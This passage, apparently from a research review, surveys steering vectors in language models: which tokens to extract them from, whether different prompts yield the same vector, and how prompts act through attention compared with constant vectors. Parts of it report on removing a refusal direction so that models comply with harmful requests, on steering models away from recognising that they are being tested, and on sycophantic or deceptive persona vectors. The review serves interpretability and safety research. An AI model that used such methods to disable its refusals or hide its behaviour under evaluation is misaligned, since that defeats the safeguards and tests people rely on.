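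Persona traits also differ from most of the other targets. Flattery usually continues throughout an answer, so a token in the middle has flattery both before and after it. Ye and colleagues call the activations at such tokens mixed states. To test this idea, they took vectors from activations averaged over the prompt and answer, then removed the component along a direction obtained from states before the behaviour. Steering success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. The two kinds of vector therefore share a component that matters for steering, but that component need not represent preparation for the behaviour. If both vectors contained a general representation of happiness, removing it would have the same effect.

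The conflict nearly disappears when the vector is built as a difference in means, as persona vectors are. With that method in Gemma, the averaged prompt and answer succeeded on 0.969 of persona tests and the last prompt token on 0.934. Over all four families, the scores were 0.786 and 0.767. The last prompt token leads overall in Gemma because of two other methods, one based on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and one on features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into simpler parts). Removing the prompt lowered the score even on persona tests, where the averaged answer alone scored 0.670. This breakdown covers only one model, but it suggests that for persona traits, keeping the prompt in context matters more than picking the last token.

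Averaging activations over all tokens can also work better when the goal is to reproduce the general character of many texts, which a single token may not represent. *EPSVec* (2026) builds vectors that make a model write text resembling a given dataset. On film reviews, averaging mostly worked better than using the last token, and at one privacy setting it raised a measure of similarity to the real text from 66.5 to 72.3.

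### Four tokens at the end of the same prompt

Reading activations from the end of the prompt still leaves a choice of token. In Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt ends with the same four template tokens: a marker that opens the speaker's label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a newline. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, extracted vectors from each of these four tokens for 512 concepts. They contrasted prompts that began with a line such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" with prompts without one.

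The share of mood concepts that could be steered was about 73% with the opening marker and 99% with the closing marker. For fears, it was about 75% with the opening marker and 10% with the closing one. These figures come from a trained method of finding the direction, but the difference in means showed a similar trend. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adds that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position.

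All four tokens come after the instruction and before the answer, close to the boundary that Ye and colleagues describe. Their distinction between preparation and trace does not explain why one token works for fears and another for moods. Because the token that works can differ between traits, a failed vector is weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for a trait. The direction might be available one token earlier.

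Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token separately at each layer, picking the one with the highest attention to the line that introduces the concept. This raised average success to 78%, from 61% with the best fixed token. They treat attention to that line as a sign that the concept is active. But the line also contains a command and particular words, and a token that attends to it can pick up information about those too. High attention therefore shows that the prompt has an influence, but not which part of it is responsible.

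### Preparation for the next step, or a lasting disposition

A vector taken from activations just before the answer might encode "start flattering now" rather than "flatter whenever there is a chance". Ordinary steering experiments can't easily distinguish the two. Constant steering adds the vector at every token, so it would renew an instruction to start flattering throughout the answer. And if the question invites flattery from the first word of the answer, both kinds of vector produce the same text.

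Some behaviours have a single moment at which steering works best. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that steering a verb's tense or aspect works best when the vector is added just before the model generates the verb. Steering late or for too long could make the text drift off topic or become incoherent. Sycophancy has no single best moment, because one answer can contain several opportunities for it or none.

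Activations at the last token before a reply can predict which emotions are represented at the start of the reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters who felt them (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They then measured these emotions at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model replies. The values there correlated at 0.87 with the average over the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. The comparison used eight prompts and only the first 20 tokens of each reply, about a sentence or two.

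Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, and do not track a character's mood throughout a conversation. To look for a more lasting emotional state, they trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character hides an emotion or talks about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so they suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. They suggest that a lasting state, if one exists, may be nonlinear, or may lie in the information that attention stores for each token and retrieves when needed.

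The same could be true of a disposition. A model told to be sycophantic could attend to the instruction each time the user shows it a poem, without any activation representing sycophancy between poems. A vector read from one token would then capture only one use of the disposition.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added steering vectors only at the last prompt token, or at five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering at every token. It even influenced how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of mathematical reasoning. The effect could persist in the activations or through the generated text. In one of their examples, the model's first word after steering is "Sorry", and a model that has written "Sorry" will tend to refuse whatever its internal state. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell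 from their experiments which explanation is right.

Researchers could test whether the vector leaves a lasting change in the stored activations or affects later behavior only through the text generated in between. Suppose a user asks for the total of some figures and then for an opinion on a poem. Researchers would add the sycophancy vector only at the last prompt token, supply the same neutral answer to the sum in the steered and unsteered runs, and then let the model write freely about the poem. If the steered model praised the poem more, the vector must have left a lasting change in the stored activations, because the text before the opinion was identical in both runs. A run with the written instruction in place of the vector would show how much praise to expect.

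If the praise did not increase, the vector might mean "flatter next", or it might represent a disposition that only has an effect when it is present at each token. Researchers could distinguish these in a second run by adding the vector at every token while the model writes the whole answer. A "flatter next" vector should add praise to the arithmetic as well, while a disposition vector should mainly affect the poem and change the arithmetic only as much as the written instruction does. Both tests could be run with a vector from the last prompt token and one averaged over the answer, since the two steer persona traits about equally well in Gemma but need not represent the same thing.

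## Whether different prompts for the same thing give the same vector

One can prompt a model for sycophancy with "be sycophantic", "flatter the user", the same instruction in French, or a few sample dialogues full of flattery. If a steering vector reflects what these prompts mean, vectors derived from them should point in similar directions and change behaviour in similar ways. If it reflects a prompt's wording, language or layout instead, the vectors should differ, and each should work best on text that resembles its source prompt.

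Two vectors can have similar effects even when their directions differ. Suppose two prompts give the vectors s + f₁ and s + f₂. The shared part s has length 1, and the prompt-specific parts f₁ and f₂ each have length 3 and are at right angles to s and to each other. The cosine of the two vectors is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. But adding either vector with the same coefficient moves the model's activations equally far along s, so if only s affects sycophancy, they steer equally well. Similarly, Braun found that vectors from different types of prompt differed widely in direction but tended to work well on the same datasets.

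Similar effects don't prove that two vectors share a component, either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that induce the same behaviour.

### How researchers extract a function vector

The most detailed comparisons use short tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word, and a type of steering vector called a function vector. The attention mechanism in each layer consists of many attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. A difference in means includes whatever all the heads contribute. A function vector includes the outputs of only a few heads, chosen because they help the model do the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe the standard procedure:

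1. Write prompts that show the task through examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", and keep those that the model completes correctly.
2. Record the output of every head at the last token, and average it over the prompts.
3. Write corrupted prompts in which the answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task.
4. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 2. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. This replacement is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching.
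5. Repeat this for every head, and pick the 20 heads with the largest average rise across tasks.
6. For each task, add up the averages of these 20 heads. The sum is the function vector.

Step 4 adds a head to the vector only if the head's output makes the correct answer more likely. This is an advantage over taking a difference in mean activations, which can include components that have no effect on behaviour.

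### Instructions and demonstrations use mostly different heads

Davidson and colleagues extended this procedure from examples to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Instead of shuffled examples, their corrupted prompts contained random text to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages from a natural text corpus, or instructions for other tasks. They tested several small models on about 50 tasks.

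Vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models when the prompt contained neither an instruction nor examples. But they came mostly from different attention heads than vectors derived from demonstrations. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of vector, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is more overlap than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

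In most models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone, which suggests they contain complementary information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from steering more strongly.

Some of the difference between the heads found with instructions and those found with demonstrations may come from the corrupted prompts. Shuffled examples still look like examples, whereas random text doesn't look like an instruction, so a head that responds to any instruction could score well in the instruction search and have no counterpart in the demonstration search. Davidson and colleagues note that, among the corrupted prompts used in the instruction search, only instructions for other tasks indicate that there is a task. However, the choice of corrupted prompt had little effect on which heads scored highest, so this is probably not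 the main explanation. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that there could be a common representation that the function vector method doesn't detect.

### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used only demonstrations and varied their format. Their seven concepts were antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple, fruit), causes and effects (rain, wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

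The function vectors grouped by format more than by concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't explain the grouping.

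Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent the concept regardless of format. For each head, they made a table of how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They made a second table with a 1 for pairs that shared a concept and a 0 for the rest, and used the rank correlation between the two tables as the head's score. A head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar whether the prompts are in English, French or multiple-choice form. They summed the top-scoring heads' outputs to get a concept vector. This procedure doesn't test whether the heads affect the model's answer.

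The two methods shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models, and between zero and four of their top 20.

To compare the vectors, the researchers used prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt gives three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, then two English-to-French translations, then a new word. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without steering gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

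| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore contains the idea of an antonym and a push toward French. Vectors from Spanish prompts increased the likelihood of French translations almost as much, so the push seems to be toward foreign languages in general. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promotes the bracket before an answer letter.

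A researcher who extracted and tested vectors only in English would have missed that the English function vector depended on the format. That vector had the largest effect on "sweet" of all six.

Concept vectors were more consistent. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts promoted Spanish antonyms, so they seem to represent "antonym" rather than "English antonym". But they generally had smaller effects than function vectors in the matching format, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains.

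The original search for function-vector heads copied outputs only between prompts of the same format, which may have favoured format-specific heads, so Opiełka and colleagues repeated it across formats. They again found heads from the original function vectors and none of the top concept-vector heads. The largest average increase in the probability of the correct answer was 0.41 when copying from French to English and 0.23 from multiple-choice to English, but only 0.02 from English to multiple-choice. So outputs from one format can help in another even though the vectors are nearly orthogonal, which fits the earlier example of a small shared part.

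This makes it harder to find a vector for what a prompt means. The vector that steers best can partly encode the prompt's format, and the vector that is most stable across formats can represent something the model doesn't use to produce the behaviour.

### Changing the wording or the language

Changing only the wording matters much less. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested them on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf's "function vectors" are differences in means between prompts with examples and prompts without them.

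In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for plurals had an accuracy of 0.85 on their own template and 0.89 on the others. Accuracy fell from 0.89 on a vector's own template to 0.79 on the others for past tenses, and from 0.83 to 0.66 for translation into Spanish, the largest drop. Vectors transferred between different styles of template as well as they did within one style. Within a task, the cosine similarity between two vectors barely predicted whether one would work on the other's template.

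These results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues because Nadaf's templates differ less from one another. They all ask for an open-ended answer, whereas the vector that promoted the bracket came from multiple-choice questions. Every template also contains a keyword for its task, so a representation of that word could be part of what transfers. Nadaf's finding about cosines suggests that near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of a format-specific vector. The bracket and the French words are stronger evidence.

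Research on languages mostly concerns refusal, which is closer to a disposition. The usual refusal vector comes from contrasting harmful with harmless requests rather than from an instruction to refuse. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) derives such vectors from German, Chinese and Thai requests. Removing any one of them from the model's activations made it comply with around 90% or more of harmful requests, whatever language they were in.

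*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extends the test to languages with less training text. A direction from Belarusian worked nearly as well as one from English, but directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect, even on requests in those languages. The proposed explanation is that safety training has little effect in these languages, so the contrast gives too weak or noisy a direction. If so, two prompts with the same meaning can give different vectors because one fails to evoke the disposition.

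Persona vectors show a similar imbalance. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) summarises research in which vectors for an evil persona transferred better from languages with a lot of training text to languages with little than the other way around.

### Does "this is a test" mean the test or its format?

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and researchers have looked for a direction that represents this. Tests usually look different from ordinary requests, so a vector for "this is a test" could easily represent the format of benchmark questions instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated test recognition from format in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using linear probes rather than steering. The standard method trains a probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. Devbunova added user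 prompts rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational test. The table shows the percentage of each type that the probe classified as a test.

| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test | User prompts | Rewritten user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four types | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

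The standard probe's output depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. Rewriting the prompts in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the output depended on layout rather than style. Training a second probe on all four types of prompt fixed the errors, which suggests that the activations also contain information about context. But the rewritten prompts came from the same collection as the ordinary user prompts, so the second probe could have learned that collection's typical topics. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the standard probe's direction represents format, but weaker evidence that the second probe's direction represents testing.

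Larger models may rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters whether a text came from a test, and had another model classify the reasons they gave. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the layout of the text or artificial-looking names and data. In the two largest models, about 60% were such reasons, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the text or a benchmark the model recognised.

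Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in two of the models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few telltale formatting marks and more on the text as a whole.

Neither measurement shows what a steering vector contains. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determine its answer. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions that ask the model whether it knows it is being tested, but did not compare them with vectors from other formats. Subtracting the vector changed the model's answer from "test" to "real use" for 15.5 to 25.5% of prompts in the four smaller models and for 39 to 41% in the two largest. The difference would make sense if larger models represented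 being tested more clearly, but a more effective vector could still represent format.

### What carries over to dispositions

The results for persona vectors are more encouraging. A language model writes the contrasting prompts used to extract these vectors, and Feng and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes them. They extracted vectors using prompts from four models, steered Llama-3-8B with the vectors, and measured the effects on a personality benchmark.

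| Model that wrote the prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

Even the vectors based on the smallest model's prompts did better than a simple prompt with one adjective, which scored 8.39. The particular wording therefore isn't essential, although scores fall steadily as the model writing the prompts gets smaller. But all four models wrote the same kind of text, system prompts that demand or forbid a trait, so the vectors could all contain the same "being instructed" component. Feng and colleagues compared only the vectors' scores, not their directions, so it's unclear whether prompts from different models gave the same vector or different vectors with similar effects.

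Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, made a larger change to the prompts. They worked with base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, so they replaced the system prompt with a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and asked what Alex would do in a given situation. The resulting vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour still steered the finished chat model in its usual format. This is good evidence that a working persona vector can be derived without an instruction, and that some of what it contains carries over from stories to conversations.

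However, when Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared different ways of eliciting a persona, every method gave a vector that steered the model, but each brought out different facets of the persona. Two vectors can both raise a judge's score for evil while one makes the model cruel and the other makes it manipulative. An average trait score can hide such a difference, which is easier to notice with antonyms because there are only a few correct answers.

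Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) also found broad transfer in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They studied how often a model admits in its written reasoning that a hint in the prompt was a factor, a habit that matters for monitoring AI systems. They built vectors for this habit in four ways. Two were differences in means, one from the model's own reasoning and one from texts based on templates. The other two were optimised until the model produced a target text, and one of those targets mentioned no specific hint. On a set of general-knowledge questions, all four vectors raised the rate of admissions in Gemma-3 12B by 24 to 28 percentage points.

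Vectors built from one type of hint, such as a professor's opinion, worked about as well on other types, such as a tip from an insider. The vectors for three of the four hint types pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. But a vector from one dataset worked on other datasets even though their vectors did not point in similar directions. The effects were small or absent in the two smaller models, and the comparison between hint types used a dataset on which even the 12B model improved by only about 7 points.

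The numbers from short tasks probably don't apply to dispositions. A function vector comes from the last token before a one-word answer, where the language and layout of that answer matter a lot. A persona vector usually averages over a whole response, so any single bracket has little influence. Features that run through the response, such as length, enthusiasm or bullet points, are more likely to remain in the vector. If every sycophantic answer in the data is long and enthusiastic, the vector may produce long, enthusiastic answers, just as the French antonym vector produced French words.

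The limits of concept vectors may also matter less for dispositions. A concept vector has little effect unless the prompt already contains the task, but a request for an opinion on a poem already tends to elicit some flattery, so a vector that only strengthens an existing tendency might be enough to make a model more sycophantic. Such a vector would be less useful for a trait that the model rarely shows without being asked.

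Agreement between vectors alone doesn't show that they capture the disposition a prompt evokes, because a consistent vector may hardly affect behaviour. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, extracted vectors from system prompts for six roles, including a corporate lawyer and a law professor. In each role, the models answered questions from that role's field and from the fields of the others. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a role's vectors from the two sets of questions were more similar to each other than to the vectors for other roles. Adding the vectors raised the share of coherent answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen but by at most 7 in Llama. In Llama, a written role prompt did about 20 points better than the vector.

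## How a prompt acts inside the model, compared with adding one constant vector

A written instruction stays in the context for the whole answer. When a model processes "be sycophantic", every layer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token of the instruction and stores them in the key-value cache. When the model later processes a token of its answer, each attention head computes a query vector from that token's activation. The head compares the query with the stored keys to get a weight for each stored value, then adds up the weighted values. What a head retrieves from "be sycophantic" therefore depends on the token the model is processing. It may retrieve a lot at the start of a sentence about the user's poem and almost nothing halfway through a long word. A constant vector adds the same numbers at every token.

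Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, worked out what the best constant replacement for a prompt would be. They start from an earlier proof about a single transformer block, which is one layer's attention and feed-forward network. If we delete an instruction from the prompt, we can reproduce its effect on the block exactly by changing the block's weights, provided the change can differ from token to token. The change at token x depends on this difference:

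δ(x) = attention output at x with the instruction − attention output at x without it

The mean of the δ(x) is the single vector closest to them in total squared error. This gives a theoretical reason for using averages, which researchers had adopted because they worked. But even the mean can fit badly. If an instruction contributes 8 at one token and 0 at the next three, the mean is 2, and adding 2 at all four tokens still leaves 75% of the squared error you would get by adding nothing.

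Mazzawi and colleagues therefore add a matrix to the vector, so that the correction also depends on the current activation. They built these patches into Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and removed the instructions. The patched model matched the prompted one at adding and multiplying numbers. When rewriting toxic sentences, it left 6.2% toxic, compared with 6.7% for the prompted model. It was less accurate at naming countries' capitals, scoring 47.6% compared with 79.0% for the prompted model.

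### Prompting written as steering

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does at each token of an answer. The model first answers a question with an instruction such as "be sycophantic" in the prompt. They then run the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtract:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

Here i is the token's position. Because the question and answer are identical in both runs, Δᵢ is the instruction's effect on the activation at token i. The equation can be rearranged so that the prompted activation equals the unprompted one plus Δᵢ, which is the form of steering. This holds for any prompt by definition, so experiments need to test whether something simpler can replace Δᵢ.

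Two assumptions would reduce it to constant steering:

- All the Δᵢ lie along one direction z, so that Δᵢ = cᵢ·z.
- The strength cᵢ is the same at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte consider the first assumption plausible where a trait has a linear direction. The second is wrong, because a sycophancy prompt in Llama-3.2-3B moved the layer 16 activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The effect was also uneven for other traits and models. It was consistently larger at sentence markers and at "branching points", where the answer could turn toward the trait or away from it.

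The prompt's effect also varies between layers. Heyman and Vandeputte separated each layer's contribution from the total that had built up in the layers below it. Layers that contributed at many tokens alternated with layers that contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work had found best for steering was either the last one with a large contribution or the one just after it. So a vector added at that layer enters the model at about the point where the prompt has had most of its effect.

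Varying the coefficient is not enough by itself to imitate this pattern. Stolfo and colleagues' rule chooses a coefficient for each activation, but it brings every token to the same level along the vector, whereas a prompt leaves the levels uneven.

### A replacement model for the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the first assumption and relax the second. Their replacement model estimates the strength at each token from the token's own activation:

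h′ = h + a·max(0, h·w + b)·z

The vector z is the steering direction, and a is an overall coefficient. The learned vector w and number b determine how strongly to steer, given the current activation h. If h·w + b is 3, the model adds 3a·z, and if it is −2, the model adds nothing. The design loosely follows attention, where the match between a query and a key also depends on a dot product with the current activation.

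They train the replacement on coherent answers in which the prompt produced the trait. One version minimises the squared difference between the replacement's activations and the prompted ones. Another instead maximises the probability of the prompted answer. The replacement can act at one layer or at all layers.

The tests covered three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three models. Raising the coefficient usually strengthens a trait but damages the text, so Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the coefficient until each method's answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The table gives the trait scores, out of 100, at that level of coherence. All the learned methods in the table were trained to match activations.

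| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

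The usual vector falls far short of the prompt it comes from. If we accept less coherent text, with a coherence of 80, its scores rise to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8.

Constant strength explains only part of the gap. In the smallest model, learning the vector instead of computing it by subtraction adds 28.5 points, even though the vector is still constant and acts at one layer. Letting the strength vary adds another 9.4 points. Steering at every layer instead of one adds more than that, and with a separate vector for each layer, constant steering does about as well as the replacement model. Constant steering can therefore produce the prompt's average level of a trait if it acts at many layers.

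The results extend beyond traits. On AxBench, difference in means scored 0.178 and 0.322 out of 2 on two Gemma models, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. The all-layer replacement model scored 0.871 and 1.120, but on the smaller Gemma model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question than the prompted model's.

### How closely the activations match

A high trait score doesn't show that the activations resemble those under the prompt, so Heyman and Vandeputte also measured a relative error. At each token, they take the length of the difference between the method's effect and the prompt's, and divide it by the length of the prompt's effect:

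relative error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(method)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

A perfect imitation of the prompt's effect scores 0, and leaving the model unsteered scores 1 because all of that effect is missing. The single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer where they act, so their activations there were further from the prompted activations than unsteered activations were.

Values can exceed 1 even when the direction is right. Suppose a prompt moves one token by 8 and the next by 1, and a constant vector in the same direction moves both by 3. The errors are 5/8 and 2/1, which average 1.31. Tokens that the prompt barely moves weigh heavily in this measure, and a constant vector moves those tokens too far.

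In later layers, the error of the single-layer methods fell below 1. In one sycophantic answer, a constant vector was added at layer 16, and by layer 26 its effects had begun to follow the prompt's pattern, strong at some tokens and weak at others. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly return to normal processing and redistribute the added signal. If so, a vector can contain usable information about sycophancy without specifying which tokens it should affect most, because the rest of the model determines that.

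The all-layer replacement model matched the prompt best. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, its error for sycophancy was lower than the error between two instructions to be sycophantic. We would expect this of a model that had learned what the instructions share. If each instruction's effect is a shared part plus an unrelated part of its own, the shared part differs from either effect by one unrelated part, while the two effects differ from each other by two. The shared part may still include the effect of being given an instruction.

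We can't infer how a prompt works just from matching its activations. The all-layer constant vectors and the all-layer replacement model both gave activations close to the prompted ones, yet their vectors at the same layer had low cosine similarity. Training adjusts all the layers jointly, so a vector at one layer can compensate for those at others. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying what a prompt does at a particular layer by replacing its effect at that layer alone and leaving the prompt's effect in place at every other layer.

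Format instructions are a problem for the first assumption, that a prompt's effect lies along one direction. For several types of format instruction, training to match activations barely reduced the error, which suggests that no single direction per layer could reproduce the instruction's effect. Training to produce the right output worked much better. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, followed 29.3% of format instructions when the single-layer replacement was trained to match activations, 62.8% when it was trained to produce the answers, and 72.5% with the written prompt.

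Some of these instructions specify a number, such as three sections, which one vector for "sections" can't express. But when Heyman and Vandeputte excluded every instruction that needs such a detail, the figures for the two kinds of training were 29.3% and 69.7%. The replacement had therefore learned to produce the prompt's behaviour in a different way from the prompt.

### Moving a persona through the attention cache

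If a prompt works because later tokens attend to its cached keys and values, changing those keys and values should change the persona. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with one pair of personas: Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and Priya, an anxious, apologetic graduate of a coding bootcamp. They used only one user question, which asked why the user's sourdough starter had died.

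The first attempt to turn Reyes into Priya added vectors to activations at layer 24 or 28, with five runs for each setting. At each token, a controller measured how far the activation was from Priya's average and pushed it toward that average. With the stronger pushes, the model cancelled the injection within one step. The next token's activation moved back by 0.98 to 1.00 times the distance of the push, and the answers still sounded mostly like Reyes, the nurse.

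The architecture alone would produce this result, although the word "cancelled" suggests that something in the model resists steering. A token's activation at layer 28 depends on the token itself and on what the layers up to 28 stored for earlier tokens. A vector added after layer 28 doesn't change what those layers stored, so it can affect the next token's activation at layer 28 only by changing which token the model writes. That activation therefore starts near its usual value whether or not anything in the model opposes the vector.

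Constant steering avoids the problem by adding the vector again at every token. A small pilot tested a fixed vector at layer 28, with one sample per setting and only the first 120 characters kept. At a strength of 1 the voice was still the nurse's, at 2 the text was fluent and in Priya's voice, and at 4 it collapsed into repetition.

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues recorded the cache from a run with Priya's prompt. They then gave the model the nurse's prompt and, at each step, replaced the cache in some of the model's 32 layers with the recorded one. They counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp", in ten answers per condition, each up to 50 tokens long. They also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, which falls when text becomes repetitive.

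| Layers replaced | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9 to 20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21 to 31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Only replacing the middle layers transferred the persona without much repetition. Replacing every layer made the model overuse Priya's phrases. In longer answers, the real Priya prompt gave 11.7 phrases per 100 words, replacing the middle layers gave 11.9, and replacing every layer gave 26.9. Each figure comes from three to five answers.

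Replacing four middle layers at a time had much less effect, with 0.5 phrases for layers 9 to 12, 5.6 for layers 13 to 16 and 6.2 for layers 17 to 20. The persona seems to enter through many layers, which would help explain why Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer methods did much better than single-layer methods.

The transplanted cache also holds the words Priya had already written, and a model may well continue in the same style when its answer already contains "um, oh no". Sun and colleagues checked this by running both prompts with an identical answer, token by token, so that the two caches differed only because of the prompts. Replacing the middle layers of the cache still moved the activations at layer 28 toward Priya nearly as much as before (3.60 versus 3.83 on their scale), so the words already written are not the whole explanation.

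Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a persona, and many of the phrases counted for Priya are hesitations that could also appear in damaged text. The transplant also replaces everything stored in those layers, as whole-state patching does with activations. It therefore locates the persona in a range of layers but doesn't show that a single direction carries it.

### Personality traits and public figures

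Some prompts depend on the lookup more than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with steering for 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For steering, they followed the persona-vector recipe and added the vector at layer 15. The prompts only told the model who or what it was. A judge model scored how well the answers showed the target behaviour.

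| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. Attention offers a natural explanation. A model told to be Marie Curie can attend to her name in the prompt and retrieve different facts when the user asks about radium, Warsaw or the Nobel Prize. A constant vector adds the same thing whatever the question. Acting extraverted requires fewer question-specific facts, so a vector averaged over questions loses less.

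Steering nearly matched prompting on traits, but its answers were much less relevant and coherent. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. On the same model, at a neighbouring layer and with coherence held equal, Heyman and Vandeputte's difference-in-means vectors scored 30.2, compared with 95.7 for the prompt. The two papers used different traits and prompts, but much of the difference between their results probably comes from whether steering was allowed to damage the text.

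The damage could raise some scores. Hallucination was among the behaviours that steering increased most relative to prompting, and a model may produce false statements just because steering has impaired its ability to follow the question. The judge could therefore give similar scores whether a vector disrupts the answer or evokes a disposition to invent facts.

### Whether prompted and steered personas are equally safe

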